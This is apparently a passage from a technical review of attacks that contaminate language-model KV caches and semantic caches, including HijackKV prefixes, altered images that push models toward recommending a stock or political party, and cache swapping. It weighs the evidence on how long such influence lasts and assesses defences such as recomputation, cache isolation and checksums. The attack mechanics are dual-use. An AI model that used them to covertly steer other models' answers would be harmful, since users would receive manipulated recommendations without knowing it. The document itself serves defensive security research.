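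| Filler tokens | Targeted success rate | Untargeted success rate | Accuracy with full prefill | Accuracy with unrepaired reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 94% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 90% | 92% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 512 | 68% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 1,024 | 55% | 67% | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 2,048 | 47% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The attack hardly weakens over the first 256 tokens, then loses 22 points by 512. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the last row, where doubling the filler lowers the rate by only 8 points. The decline does slow, since the two previous doublings lowered the rate by 22 and 12 points. But with 200 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so it is unclear whether the rate levels off or keeps falling beyond 2,048 tokens.

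The attacker also loses precision. Of the answers that changed, 98% were what the attacker wanted when there was no filler, compared with about three quarters when there were 2,048 tokens of it.

Some of this decline is unrelated to the attack. Accuracy with a full prefill fell from 0.73 to 0.65, so filler makes the passage harder for the model to use even when its states aren't contaminated. But that is a drop of about a tenth, while the targeted rate fell by half, so this effect probably explains only a small part of the decline.

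Selective recomputation made less difference as the filler grew. With no filler, the targeted rate ranged from 85% with LegoLink to 100% with unrepaired reuse. With 2,048 tokens of filler, all four rates were between 46% and 48%. Perhaps recomputation and distance remove the same fragile part of the influence, but the experiment doesn't test this.

LegoLink's accuracy without an attack is listed as 0.66 at 256 tokens, 0.83 at 512 and 0.64 at 1,024. The 0.83 is probably a misprint, because it is well above the 0.71 of a full prefill at that length. The error would not affect the success rates.

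Zhang and colleagues present the test as a simulation of a multi-turn conversation, and conclude that one contaminated cache can affect a whole conversation. However, the model writes none of the filler. In a real conversation, the model's replies would also attend to the contaminated passage, and their states could carry the influence closer to the final question. But an early reply might state the correct fact, which the model could then repeat. The test could therefore overestimate or underestimate how long the attack lasts in practice.

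### An altered image over 100 turns

Dobre and colleagues tested real conversations, in which Qwen3-VL-8B wrote every reply. For their main tests, they optimised the images on conversations with at most six unrelated turns. The attack worked almost every time in short conversations and less often in longer ones. In longer conversations, it worked most often for the political party and least often for the phone, where the success rate fell to about 20% in the longest conversations.

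The researchers then tested whether longer training conversations would help. They used 20 landmark images, the GameStop recommendation and late masking, and made three versions of each image. The table shows the success rates after 100 turns, when the longest conversation had reached 40,676 tokens.

| Unrelated turns during optimisation | Best of three versions | Average over all versions |
|---|---|---|
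| Up to 6 | 50% | 23% |
| Up to 12 | 85% | 42% |

Success with the 12-turn images stayed constant up to about 6,500 tokens, while success with the 6-turn images fell steadily after about 5,000. Optimising on up to 20 turns brought no further improvement.

The researchers chose the best version of each image by its total success over all the conversation lengths they tested. Much of the gap between the columns may come from this selection. If each version had an independent 42% chance of working, at least one of three would work 80% of the time; with a 23% chance, at least one would work 54% of the time. The reported 85% and 50% are close to these values, so success seems to depend more on the random starting point than on the picture.

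The sample is also small. Each of the 20 pictures accounts for five percentage points in the middle column, so 85% is 17 pictures and 50% is 10.

Under late masking, the image stays visible until the trigger question, so each of the 100 turns can pick up the influence directly from it. The 40,676 tokens therefore don't measure how far the influence travelled after the image was gone. The earlier cache-swap experiment suggests that this matters, because the opening turn's states were rarely enough by themselves for images made this way.

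The compaction tests are better evidence of how the influence fades after removal, though they cover far fewer turns. With early masking, the attack worked in 76% of conversations when the trigger question came right after compaction and in 56% when it came after four more turns. With late masking, the rates were 96% and 78%. These figures also use the best of three versions. The number of turns before compaction made little difference.

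### A model with short attention windows

Dobre and colleagues repeated the late-masking test on Gemma-4-12B, with one version of each image and two conversations for each. The attack worked in more than 90% of conversations with up to three unrelated turns and in 73% with six. The model never gave the attacker's answer when shown an unaltered image.

The average combines very different results for the two targets. After six turns, the GameStop recommendation still worked in 35 of 39 conversations, but the party recommendation worked in only 23 of 40, down from 38 of 40 after three turns. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the party had been the most durable target. Durability therefore seems to depend on both the model and the target, though the two models' images also came from different training procedures.

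The result is interesting because in 40 of Gemma-4-12B's 48 layers, a token can attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. The replies used in training were about 500 to 1,000 tokens long. If the test replies were similar, the image was out of range in those layers after a turn or two, and later turns could no longer pick up its influence there directly.

The other eight layers have no such limit, so later turns could still attend to the image through them. The influence could also spread indirectly, since later tokens can attend to tokens that had attended to the image. Each windowed layer can carry information about 1,000 tokens further, so 40 such layers could in principle relay it about 40,000 tokens.

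Limited windows in most layers therefore don't stop the attack, but the test doesn't show which route the attack depends on. Masking the image from the start in only the eight unrestricted layers would help to separate the routes. If the attack still worked, that would show that relaying through the windows is enough.

### When the original topic returns

In *History Swapping*, the influence competes with the original request, which is still in the cache. Ganesh and colleagues describe three patterns among the 64 runs in which the topic changed from espresso to stars. In some, the model switched at once and stayed with stars until the end. In others, it switched at once but later alternated between coffee and stars. In the rest, it continued with coffee for a while before switching. They don't say how many runs followed each pattern.

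In one run, the model switched topic about 800 tokens after its cache was altered. A test at 500 tokens would have counted this run as a failure, while a test at 1,000 would have counted it as a success. The effect of an altered cache can therefore appear late as well as fade, and tests at a few fixed distances can miss this.

The original topic also returned in a more specific way. Models often produced an espresso table, like the one mentioned earlier, near the end of their answers, even after a long passage about stars.

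The star topic persists partly because of the stored state and partly because of the model's own output. Once the model has written a paragraph about stars, that paragraph is part of the visible text and makes the model more likely to stay on the topic. The image tests rule out this second cause by counting an attack as failed if the target appears in an earlier reply.

The observation periods were also short. When the limit was 4,096 tokens, the median answer was 2,034 tokens long, and three quarters of the answers had ended by token 2,139. A third of these runs (36) had a swap planned at about token 2,458, so most of those 36 probably ended before any tampering. The reported 20% rate of topic changes may therefore be too low. A "persistent" change usually means one that lasted for the rest of a fairly short answer.

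All the runs consisted of a single question and answer. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that an attack with no visible effect in one answer could show up in a later turn, but they didn't test this.

### Does the decay come from the training?

A falling success rate may be due to the attacker optimising for short distances rather than to a limit on how far stored states can carry an influence. Dobre and colleagues suggest this explanation for their 6-turn images, and the improvement with 12 turns supports it.

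Some of the improvement could come from extra optimisation steps. The researchers gave each conversation length about 285 steps, so the 12-turn images received about 3,700 in total and the 6-turn images 2,000. But the 20-turn images received about 6,000 and did no better than the 12-turn ones, so more steps don't always help.

The attack also kept working at lengths well beyond those used in training. Its basic version cuts each training reply to 256 characters, or roughly 60 tokens. If the longer runs used the same setting, 12 training turns contained fewer than 1,000 tokens of replies, but success held steady up to about 6,500 tokens.

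HijackKV's influence may decay for a similar reason. Zhang and colleagues optimise the prefix with the question directly after the shared passage, so the optimisation does not select for influence that survives filler. They could test this explanation by varying the amount of filler during optimisation, as Dobre and colleagues vary the number of turns.

Another experiment by Dobre and colleagues suggests that the influence keeps the same form over long distances. They ran the same conversation with the altered image and with the original, and compared the model's internal state just before it answered the trigger question. They averaged the differences to get a single direction, then scored each new attack by how far it moved the model's state in that direction. At each length beyond 2,800 tokens, up to 12,800, a randomly chosen successful attack scored higher than a randomly chosen failed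 one 90% to 95% of the time, with no decline as the distance grew. They haven't tested whether pushing the state in this direction causes the model to give the attacker's answer, so the direction may only be correlated with success.

Training length can't explain all of the decay. The images for Gemma-4-12B were optimised on conversations with up to six turns, and success fell sharply at six. The compaction images were optimised with up to four turns after the summary, but success still fell over those four turns. The measured distances are best treated as what current attacks achieve, since a better attack might reach further and nobody has found the limit.

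### Why the results don't form one curve

HijackKV's targeted rate was 47% after 2,048 tokens, while the best images worked in 85% of cases after about 40,000. These figures do not show that the image attack lasts 20 times as long.

First, the two tests measure different kinds of distance. HijackKV's prefix is gone before the victim's request begins, so the influence has to come from the contaminated passage that precedes the filler, whereas the image stays visible until the trigger question. Distance in turns is also hard to compare. The 100-turn conversations had about 400 tokens per turn, so HijackKV's longest test is about as long as five of those turns. Six turns with Gemma-4-12B probably took up 3,000 to 6,000 tokens.

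The definitions of success differ too. HijackKV must replace a short answer supported by the passage with a particular false one. The image attack must make the model give a recommendation it would normally refuse to give, and the target must not appear in any earlier reply. A longer conversation gives the target more chances to appear too soon, so the image attack's success rate can fall even if its influence doesn't weaken. The keyword test can also miss partial effects. In long conversations, Dobre and colleagues sometimes saw the model recommend a different party from the attacker's, which counts as a failure even though the unaltered model would normally refuse to name any party.

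Finally, the 85% depends on choosing the best of three versions, while HijackKV's figures involve no such selection. The images' average of 42% is fairer to compare with HijackKV's 47%, but the other differences remain. Each curve shows how one attack's success rate changes with distance under its own conditions. Ranking the attacks would require testing them with the same model, conversations, removal point and definition of success.

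### How long an entry stays in a real cache

Across users, however, a stored entry's influence doesn't weaken with each use, because every request that loads the entry gets the same numbers. The bit flips that Yamamoto and Matsuura tested therefore had as much effect on the hundredth request as on the first. The influence ends when the server deletes the entry or no further request matches it.

No experiment has measured how long a contaminated entry lasts. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the entry was in the cache when the victim's request arrived. Zhu and colleagues kept their store fixed while they tested related questions, so no entry could age, be deleted or be replaced by a newer one.

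Records from a commercial service give some idea of the timescale. In *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) analysed exact-prefix reuse in requests to Alibaba's cloud from December 2024 and February 2025. They assumed an unlimited cache and measured the time until each block's last reuse.

| | Chat and similar consumer services | Requests from business software |
|---|---|---|
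| 80% of reuses come within | 10 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 90% of blocks have their last reuse within | 612 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Longest time to last reuse | 800 minutes | 1,200 minutes |

Most blocks would be of little use to an attacker because nobody needs them again after a few minutes at most. A small number remain in use for many hours, and in business software these are mostly system prompts. The most reused 10% of blocks account for 77% of all reuse, and they are the hardest to contaminate.

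A server with limited memory may delete a cache entry before anyone needs it. Wang and colleagues estimate that a graphics processor running a 7-billion-parameter model at five requests per second would take at least a minute to fill the memory available for caches. A contaminated entry that nobody used could disappear soon after that, although many servers also move older entries to ordinary memory, which often has several times as much room.

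They also found that users rarely reused states from other users' requests. This is little reassurance about position-independent reuse, because that could also occur when two employees send the same handbook after different instructions. The records also predate much of the recent growth in AI agents, which often load the same files and skill descriptions.

Newer data doesn't fill this gap. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) examines several kinds of workload but, like the earlier data, counts only exact-prefix reuse, and it doesn't model a cache of limited size.

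The Alibaba records might allow a first estimate of how often users share text that a position-independent cache could reuse. The records contain no text, but they give a hash for each group of four consecutive tokens, and a sample is public. If each hash depends only on its own four tokens, researchers could look for long runs of matching hashes at any position in different users' requests. This would miss shared passages that start at different points within a group of four, so the estimate would be a minimum.

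## Protecting the cache

An operator can delete a contaminated entry, but finding one is hard because the text stored with it usually looks harmless. Most defences therefore apply to every request, changing how the server stores or reuses states.

### Full recomputation

If a server runs a full prefill and generates a new answer for every request, it cannot give a user the contaminated cache of a shared passage or an answer stored for someone else. Rebuilding the cache also stops the image attack. In the cache-swap experiment by Dobre and colleagues, the attacker's answer never appeared when the model recomputed the cache for the same conversation from the original image.

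Recomputing cached states does not stop every attack. If a stored response contains the wrong answer, recomputing its states removes the influence of the discarded reasoning but leaves the wrong answer in the prompt. A fresh prefill replaces states that were altered earlier, but it doesn't help if a bit flips between the prefill and the answer, as in *CacheTrap*. A fault in the block table, as in *BlockJack*, could also redirect a request even if it computed all its own states.

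Recomputing cached states gives up the whole saving from reuse and sometimes lowers accuracy. The maths model that Kontonis and colleagues trained scored 15 points lower when the system recomputed the states of its summaries. An operator could limit these losses by recomputing only for requests where a wrong answer would do serious harm. NVIDIA advises turning off prefix caching in high-risk contexts, although its advice is about timing leaks. Turning off position-independent reuse is enough to protect those requests from HijackKV, because exact-prefix reuse returns the same states as a fresh prefill.

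### Partial recomputation

With selective recomputation, the server recalculates only some of the reused tokens, which keeps part of the saving from reuse. Zhang and colleagues raised the recalculated share from 10% to 50%. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 200 HotpotQA questions, and the contaminated passage made up 30% of the context. The table gives HijackKV's targeted success rate for each way of choosing the tokens. The last column gives the average accuracy without an attack, which was 0.73 with a full prefill.

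| Reused tokens recalculated | Random choice | LegoLink | CacheBlend | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 85% | 89% | 89% | 0.66 |
| 20% | 72% | 81% | 81% | 78% | 0.69 |
| 30% | 65% | 71% | 73% | 70% | 0.71 |
| 40% | 43% | 63% | 55% | 54% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 31% | 49% | 38% | 39% | 0.72 |

At 30% recalculation, accuracy has almost recovered, but the attack still works 70% of the time. An operator who tuned the system on ordinary questions would see no reason to recalculate more.

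When at least 20% of tokens are refreshed, choosing them at random protects better than either purpose-built method, CacheBlend or LegoLink. At 50%, the lead over CacheBlend is small for a test of 200 questions, but the lead over LegoLink is substantial. LegoLink always refreshes the start of each chunk, which may leave the attacker's influence intact further in, while random choice spreads the refreshed tokens over the whole passage. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this result, and it comes from one model and one dataset.

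They do conclude that recalculating more tokens protects better than reusing fewer. They compare two settings, in which they say contaminated states make up 15% and 14% of the context, and the rate is 39 points lower in the setting with more recalculation. But according to their table, the server recalculated only 10% of the reused tokens in the other setting, not 30%, so the contaminated share there was 18%. The conclusion still holds, because the three methods averaged 62% when contaminated states made up only 9% of the context but the server had recalculated little, compared with 39% in the last row above.

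Zhang and colleagues also tested two stronger methods. Hybrid combines the selection rules of LegoLink and CacheBlend. The other method recalculates the tokens that receive the most attention from the user's question. Overhead is given as a multiple of Hybrid's overhead at 20%.

| Reused tokens recalculated | Hybrid: targeted success | Hybrid: cost | Attention-based: targeted success | Attention-based: cost |
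|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 1.00 | 49.5% | 1.15 |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.84 | 35.5% | 2.06 |
| 60% | 29% | 2.63 | 22.5% | 2.97 |
| 80% | 11.5% | 3.53 | 13% | 4.02 |

At a ratio of 20%, the attention-based method leaves the attacker with a lower success rate than Hybrid does at 40%, and takes much less work. This makes sense, because a contaminated token can affect the answer only if later tokens attend to it. If Hybrid faced the same attack as the methods in the first table, it did no better than random choice at 20% and worse than random choice at 40%.

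The overhead figures don't show how much of a full prefill each method saves. Extending Hybrid's figures to 100% gives about 4.4, so at 80% the server would do roughly four fifths of the work of full recomputation, and about one attack in nine would still succeed. At that point, full recomputation seems the better choice. Attacks adapted to recomputation regain some of their success, so all these success rates may be too low.

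### Why pruning and compression help little

Some defences delete cache entries instead of recalculating them. RobustKV, designed to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), deletes the entries that receive little attention. CachePrune, designed to stop prompt injection, deletes entries linked to particular neurons. When Zhang and colleagues used either method to remove half the cache, HijackKV's targeted success rate was still 79%. Recalculating half the reused tokens lowered it to 39%.

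Deletion fails because it doesn't change the entries that remain. The contaminated passage contains the answer to the user's question, so the model attends strongly to that passage and RobustKV keeps it. According to Zhang and colleagues, CachePrune fails because each prefix produces different states, so no fixed set of neurons identifies the attack.

Deleting the wrong entries can strengthen an attack. In the earlier example with two cached tokens, changing the value of token 1 moved the output from 8.8 to −8.8. Token 2 received only 12% of the attention, so a pruning rule would delete it. All the attention would then go to token 1, and the output would be −10.

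Compression methods that save memory follow a similar rule, since they are designed to keep the entries that most influence the answer. HijackKV's targeted success rate averaged 97% across the compression methods that Zhang and colleagues tried. For future systems, they suggest compressing the unimportant entries and recalculating the important ones, so that most of the cache comes from the user's own request. Despite its name, the Hybrid method in the table only recalculates entries.

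### Rules for storing and sharing states

The following defences act earlier, when the server stores an entry or decides who may use it.

| Defence | Families of attack it stops | Cost | Tests against these attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches for users | Contaminated shared text, discarded reasoning and semantic-cache poisoning, unless attacker and victim share a cache | No reuse between users | None for the KV-cache attacks; the protection follows from the design |
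| Storing only plain caches | Contaminated shared text, and the hidden part of discarded reasoning | An extra prefill for each new chunk, and some accuracy | Only for discarded reasoning |
| Records of which text produced each state | None directly; they help to find and delete bad entries | A little storage | None |
| Inspection of all contributing text before storage | Contaminated shared text, discarded reasoning and planted answers, if the scanner recognises them | More scanning | None on the full text |
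| Rejection of states that deviate too far | Possibly contaminated shared text and large direct alterations | Some recomputation, and the loss of harmless entries | None |

None of these defences stops an altered image that stays within one user's conversation.

#### Separate caches

Operators have to decide to isolate users' caches. Yamamoto and Matsuura report that vLLM has had prefix caching on by default since version 0.6.0. In the version they tested, 0.18.1rc0, all customers on a server shared cached blocks unless requests carried a salt. SGLang arranges its cache as a tree to share as much as possible between requests, according to Zhang and colleagues. HijackKV can't exploit these defaults because they share only exact prefixes. But an operator who turns on CacheBlend in LMCache for speed may not realise that sharing between users then carries a different risk.

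Protection also depends on how finely the operator divides the cache. Yamamoto and Matsuura note that salts usually separate organisations or groups of customers, not individuals. That would protect one company from another, but it would not protect a company's customers from each other if its public assistant sends all their questions with the same salt. In the returns-policy example, the attacker is one of those customers.

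NVIDIA suggests putting a random session identifier near the start of each prompt, so that two users' prompts soon diverge and the server can't reuse one user's states for the other. This works with exact-prefix reuse, but a position-independent cache ignores everything before a chunk when looking it up, so two users with different identifiers would still share the states of the same FAQ passage. NVIDIA also suggests separate partitions or lookup keys for each customer, which would work with both kinds of reuse.

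The performance lost by separating users' caches depends on how much users benefit from each other's. They rarely did in the Alibaba records, but those records cover only exact-prefix reuse. An operator could also keep one shared cache for the system prompt. Nothing a user writes can come before that text, so its cached states can't depend on an attacker's input.

Isolation gives weaker protection against hardware faults. A software partition doesn't prevent a bit flip, although the flip would affect only the users of the partition whose memory it hits.

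#### Plain caches only

When a chunk first appears in the middle of a live request, a server that stores only plain caches can use the chunk's conditioned states to answer the request and then discard them. Before storing the chunk, the server would run it through the model again by itself.

If every chunk in a request is new, this nearly doubles the prefill work for that request, but the second run can wait until the server is less busy. The server could also wait until a chunk has appeared twice, which would avoid the extra work for the many chunks that nobody uses again. Plain caches also lose some accuracy, which selective recomputation can partly restore.

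Zhang and colleagues don't test HijackKV against such a system, but the attack should fail there because the attacker's prefix plays no part in the stored states. The defence is only partly effective against R2ECAP. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, a plain cache still misled the models in some cases, because the wrong answer is in the text. This defence would also remove the intended benefit from systems that store reasoning on purpose, so separate caches are probably a better choice for them.

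#### Records of contributing text

A position-independent cache could store, next to each chunk, a fingerprint of the text that preceded it and the name of the account that sent the request. vLLM's chained hashes already contain such a fingerprint, but vLLM requires the preceding text to match, while a position-independent cache would keep the fingerprint only as a label. The added storage is negligible, since a SHA-256 fingerprint takes up 32 bytes and 16 tokens of cache take up about 13 MB for the 13-billion-parameter model that Kwon and colleagues describe.

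Such a record would let the operator explain a wrong answer by identifying the request that produced the entry and every other entry from the same request. If the operator also keeps the text, they can recompute an entry in its original context and compare it with the stored one, which would reveal tampering in memory. The server could also use the record to enforce rules, such as sharing a state between users only if all the preceding text came from the operator.

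The record doesn't show whether the preceding text was malicious, and the label spreads quickly. Once an agent has read an untrusted web page or image, every later state in the conversation depends on it, including those for the agent's own replies and any summary whose states the system keeps. A strict rule would soon exclude nearly everything in a long session. Dobre and colleagues call for defences that account for what untrusted inputs leave behind in retained states, but they don't propose a way to track it.

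#### Inspection before storage

The full inspection that Zhu and colleagues recommend is only as good as its text scanner. The server can answer the user first and finish the scan before it shares the states, so the inspection doesn't have to delay the user. It doesn't protect against altered images or direct changes to memory.

#### Rejection of deviating states

Zhang and colleagues propose that the server refuse to reuse a chunk if recomputation shows that the stored states are too far from the correct ones. CacheBlend already measures such deviations to choose which tokens to recompute, so the check might add little work.

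Choosing the threshold would be difficult. In the paper's measurements, various prefixes changed a passage's states considerably, so a low threshold would reject most conditioned caches, harmless or not, and the operator might as well store plain ones. A high threshold helps only if attacks change the states more than harmless prefixes do, and the paper doesn't compare the two. The size of the change may be a poor guide anyway, since the random prefix never produced the attacker's answer. A contaminated cache is dangerous because of the direction of the change, which a limit on size doesn't measure.

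### Checking that stored data has not changed

All the defences so far assume that the memory returns what the server put into it. Yamamoto and Matsuura propose checking this with a checksum, a short number computed from all the block's contents. The server stores the checksum when the block is complete, then recomputes it each time a new request is about to reuse the block. If the two values differ, the server can discard the block and compute a new one.

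They report that this detects any single flipped bit, with negligible loss of speed. A flip can still occur just after a check, so requests the server has already scheduled may read a damaged block. The next check finds the damage, which limits the harm to one batch of requests however long the block stays in the cache. Hardware error correction also gives some protection, since it repairs one flipped bit in a unit of memory and detects two. Three or more can get past it, though, and cards with the vulnerable type of memory often have it switched off by default.

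The checksum would probably miss the flip in *CacheTrap*, which happens while the model is processing the victim's request. Someone who can rewrite the whole cache, as in *History Swapping*, might also be able to replace the checksum. The checksum cannot detect HijackKV or R2ECAP, because in both attacks the server computes the contaminated states itself and they don't change afterward.

#### Bugs that produce the wrong entry

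Software errors can give a request the wrong states without any attacker. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 such bugs from the repair histories of vLLM and SGLang. In one SGLang bug, the server released a block that its prefix cache still listed and gave the block to another request. Later users whose prompts began with the original text received states computed from that other request. In a vLLM bug, a request wrote the states for a new word, "job", into a block it shared with other requests, replacing the states for "is" in the shared text "It is".

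These bugs matter for exact-prefix reuse, which is safe only if the server reads the correct block. Ordinary memory checkers miss them because every access stays inside the single region of memory that the server reserves for all its caches.

*KVGuard* keeps a record for each block of the cache, listing which requests may read or write it and which of its entries hold valid data. It checks this record at five points, from when the block is allocated to when the graphics processor reads it. It detected all 29 known bugs and found 8 new ones, with no false alarms. With Qwen2.5-14B, it increased the time per output token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang, and its records took up at most 0.11% of the cache's size.

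Cheong and colleagues intend the tool for developers testing a new version before release, not for permanent use in a live service. They designed it to find bugs and don't test it against attackers. It might still catch the changed table entry in *BlockJack*, because the victim's request would try to read a block it has no permission to read. A contaminated cache would pass every check, since the victim's request is allowed to read it and its contents count as valid.

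#### Secrecy is a different property

*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker who reads the cache and has the model's weights can reconstruct the user's prompt. Services usually store and transmit the cache unencrypted because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow them down. The paper's defence, KV-Cloak, multiplies the stored numbers by secret matrices and shuffles each block in a new random order. The server can reverse both steps exactly, so the model's accuracy doesn't suffer, and the added delay is mostly below 1%.

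KV-Cloak doesn't protect against contaminated text, because the server would disguise the contaminated states and then restore them perfectly. It might hinder *History Swapping*, because an attacker who copied in states without knowing the secret matrices would probably corrupt the model's output instead of steering it to another topic. Corrupted output is easier to notice. This is a guess about a system built for another purpose.

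#### Checking a stored answer against a new one

A semantic cache needs a different check, because the stored answer may be intact but belong to another question. *LaCache* keeps a short fingerprint of the beginning of each stored answer. When a new question matches an entry, the language model writes the first few tokens of a fresh answer, and the cache compares their fingerprint with the stored one. The cache returns the stored answer only if the fingerprints match. Otherwise, the model continues the answer it has begun.

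The check compares the start of the cached answer with the first few tokens the model generates for the new question, so an attacker can no longer succeed just by making two questions look alike. The server still has to run a prefill on the new question and generate those tokens at every match, which reduces the saving. A planted answer could also pass if it began like the genuine one, so the number of tokens compared probably matters.

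### Detecting an attack from the model's internal state

A detector that read the model's internal state could in principle find attacks that leave no malicious text. The best evidence for this is the direction, mentioned earlier, that Dobre and colleagues found by comparing runs with the altered and the original image. They score each conversation *c* by how far the altered image moved the model's state in that direction, $\hat d$:

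$$s_c=\left(a_c^{\text{altered}}-a_c^{\text{original}}\right)\cdot\hat d$$

Here *a* is the model's internal state in each run. The AUC, the probability that a random successful attack scores higher than a random failed one, was 0.90 to 0.95 in long conversations and 0.91 over all 788 conversations. Guessing would give 0.5. Layer 28 of 36 nearly always worked best.

Nobody could use this as a detector yet, because the score requires a clean twin and an operator has only the conversation with the altered image. An operator who also had the original image could avoid the attack by answering from the clean run. Without the twin, the effect of the pixels would be mixed with everything else in the conversation that influences the model's state, and Dobre and colleagues don't report how well the direction works in that case.

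The test also compares successful attacks only with failed ones, so it doesn't measure how well the detector distinguishes attacks from ordinary conversations. Most images a real detector checked would be harmless, and an AUC indicates little about how many false alarms it would raise at a useful threshold. All the attacks in the test were meant to make the same model recommend the same stock. A different target might produce a different direction, and the operator wouldn't know the target in advance.

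Comparing two runs could still be useful without the direction. A server could rerun a small random sample of requests with a full prefill and compare the answers. If it sampled 1% of requests and a contaminated entry served 100 users, it would have a 63% chance of checking at least one of their requests. But in a position-independent cache, harmless reuse also changes many answers, so a single disagreement would be weak evidence of contamination. The operator would have to look for entries that repeatedly cause disagreements, and by then more users would have received the wrong answer.
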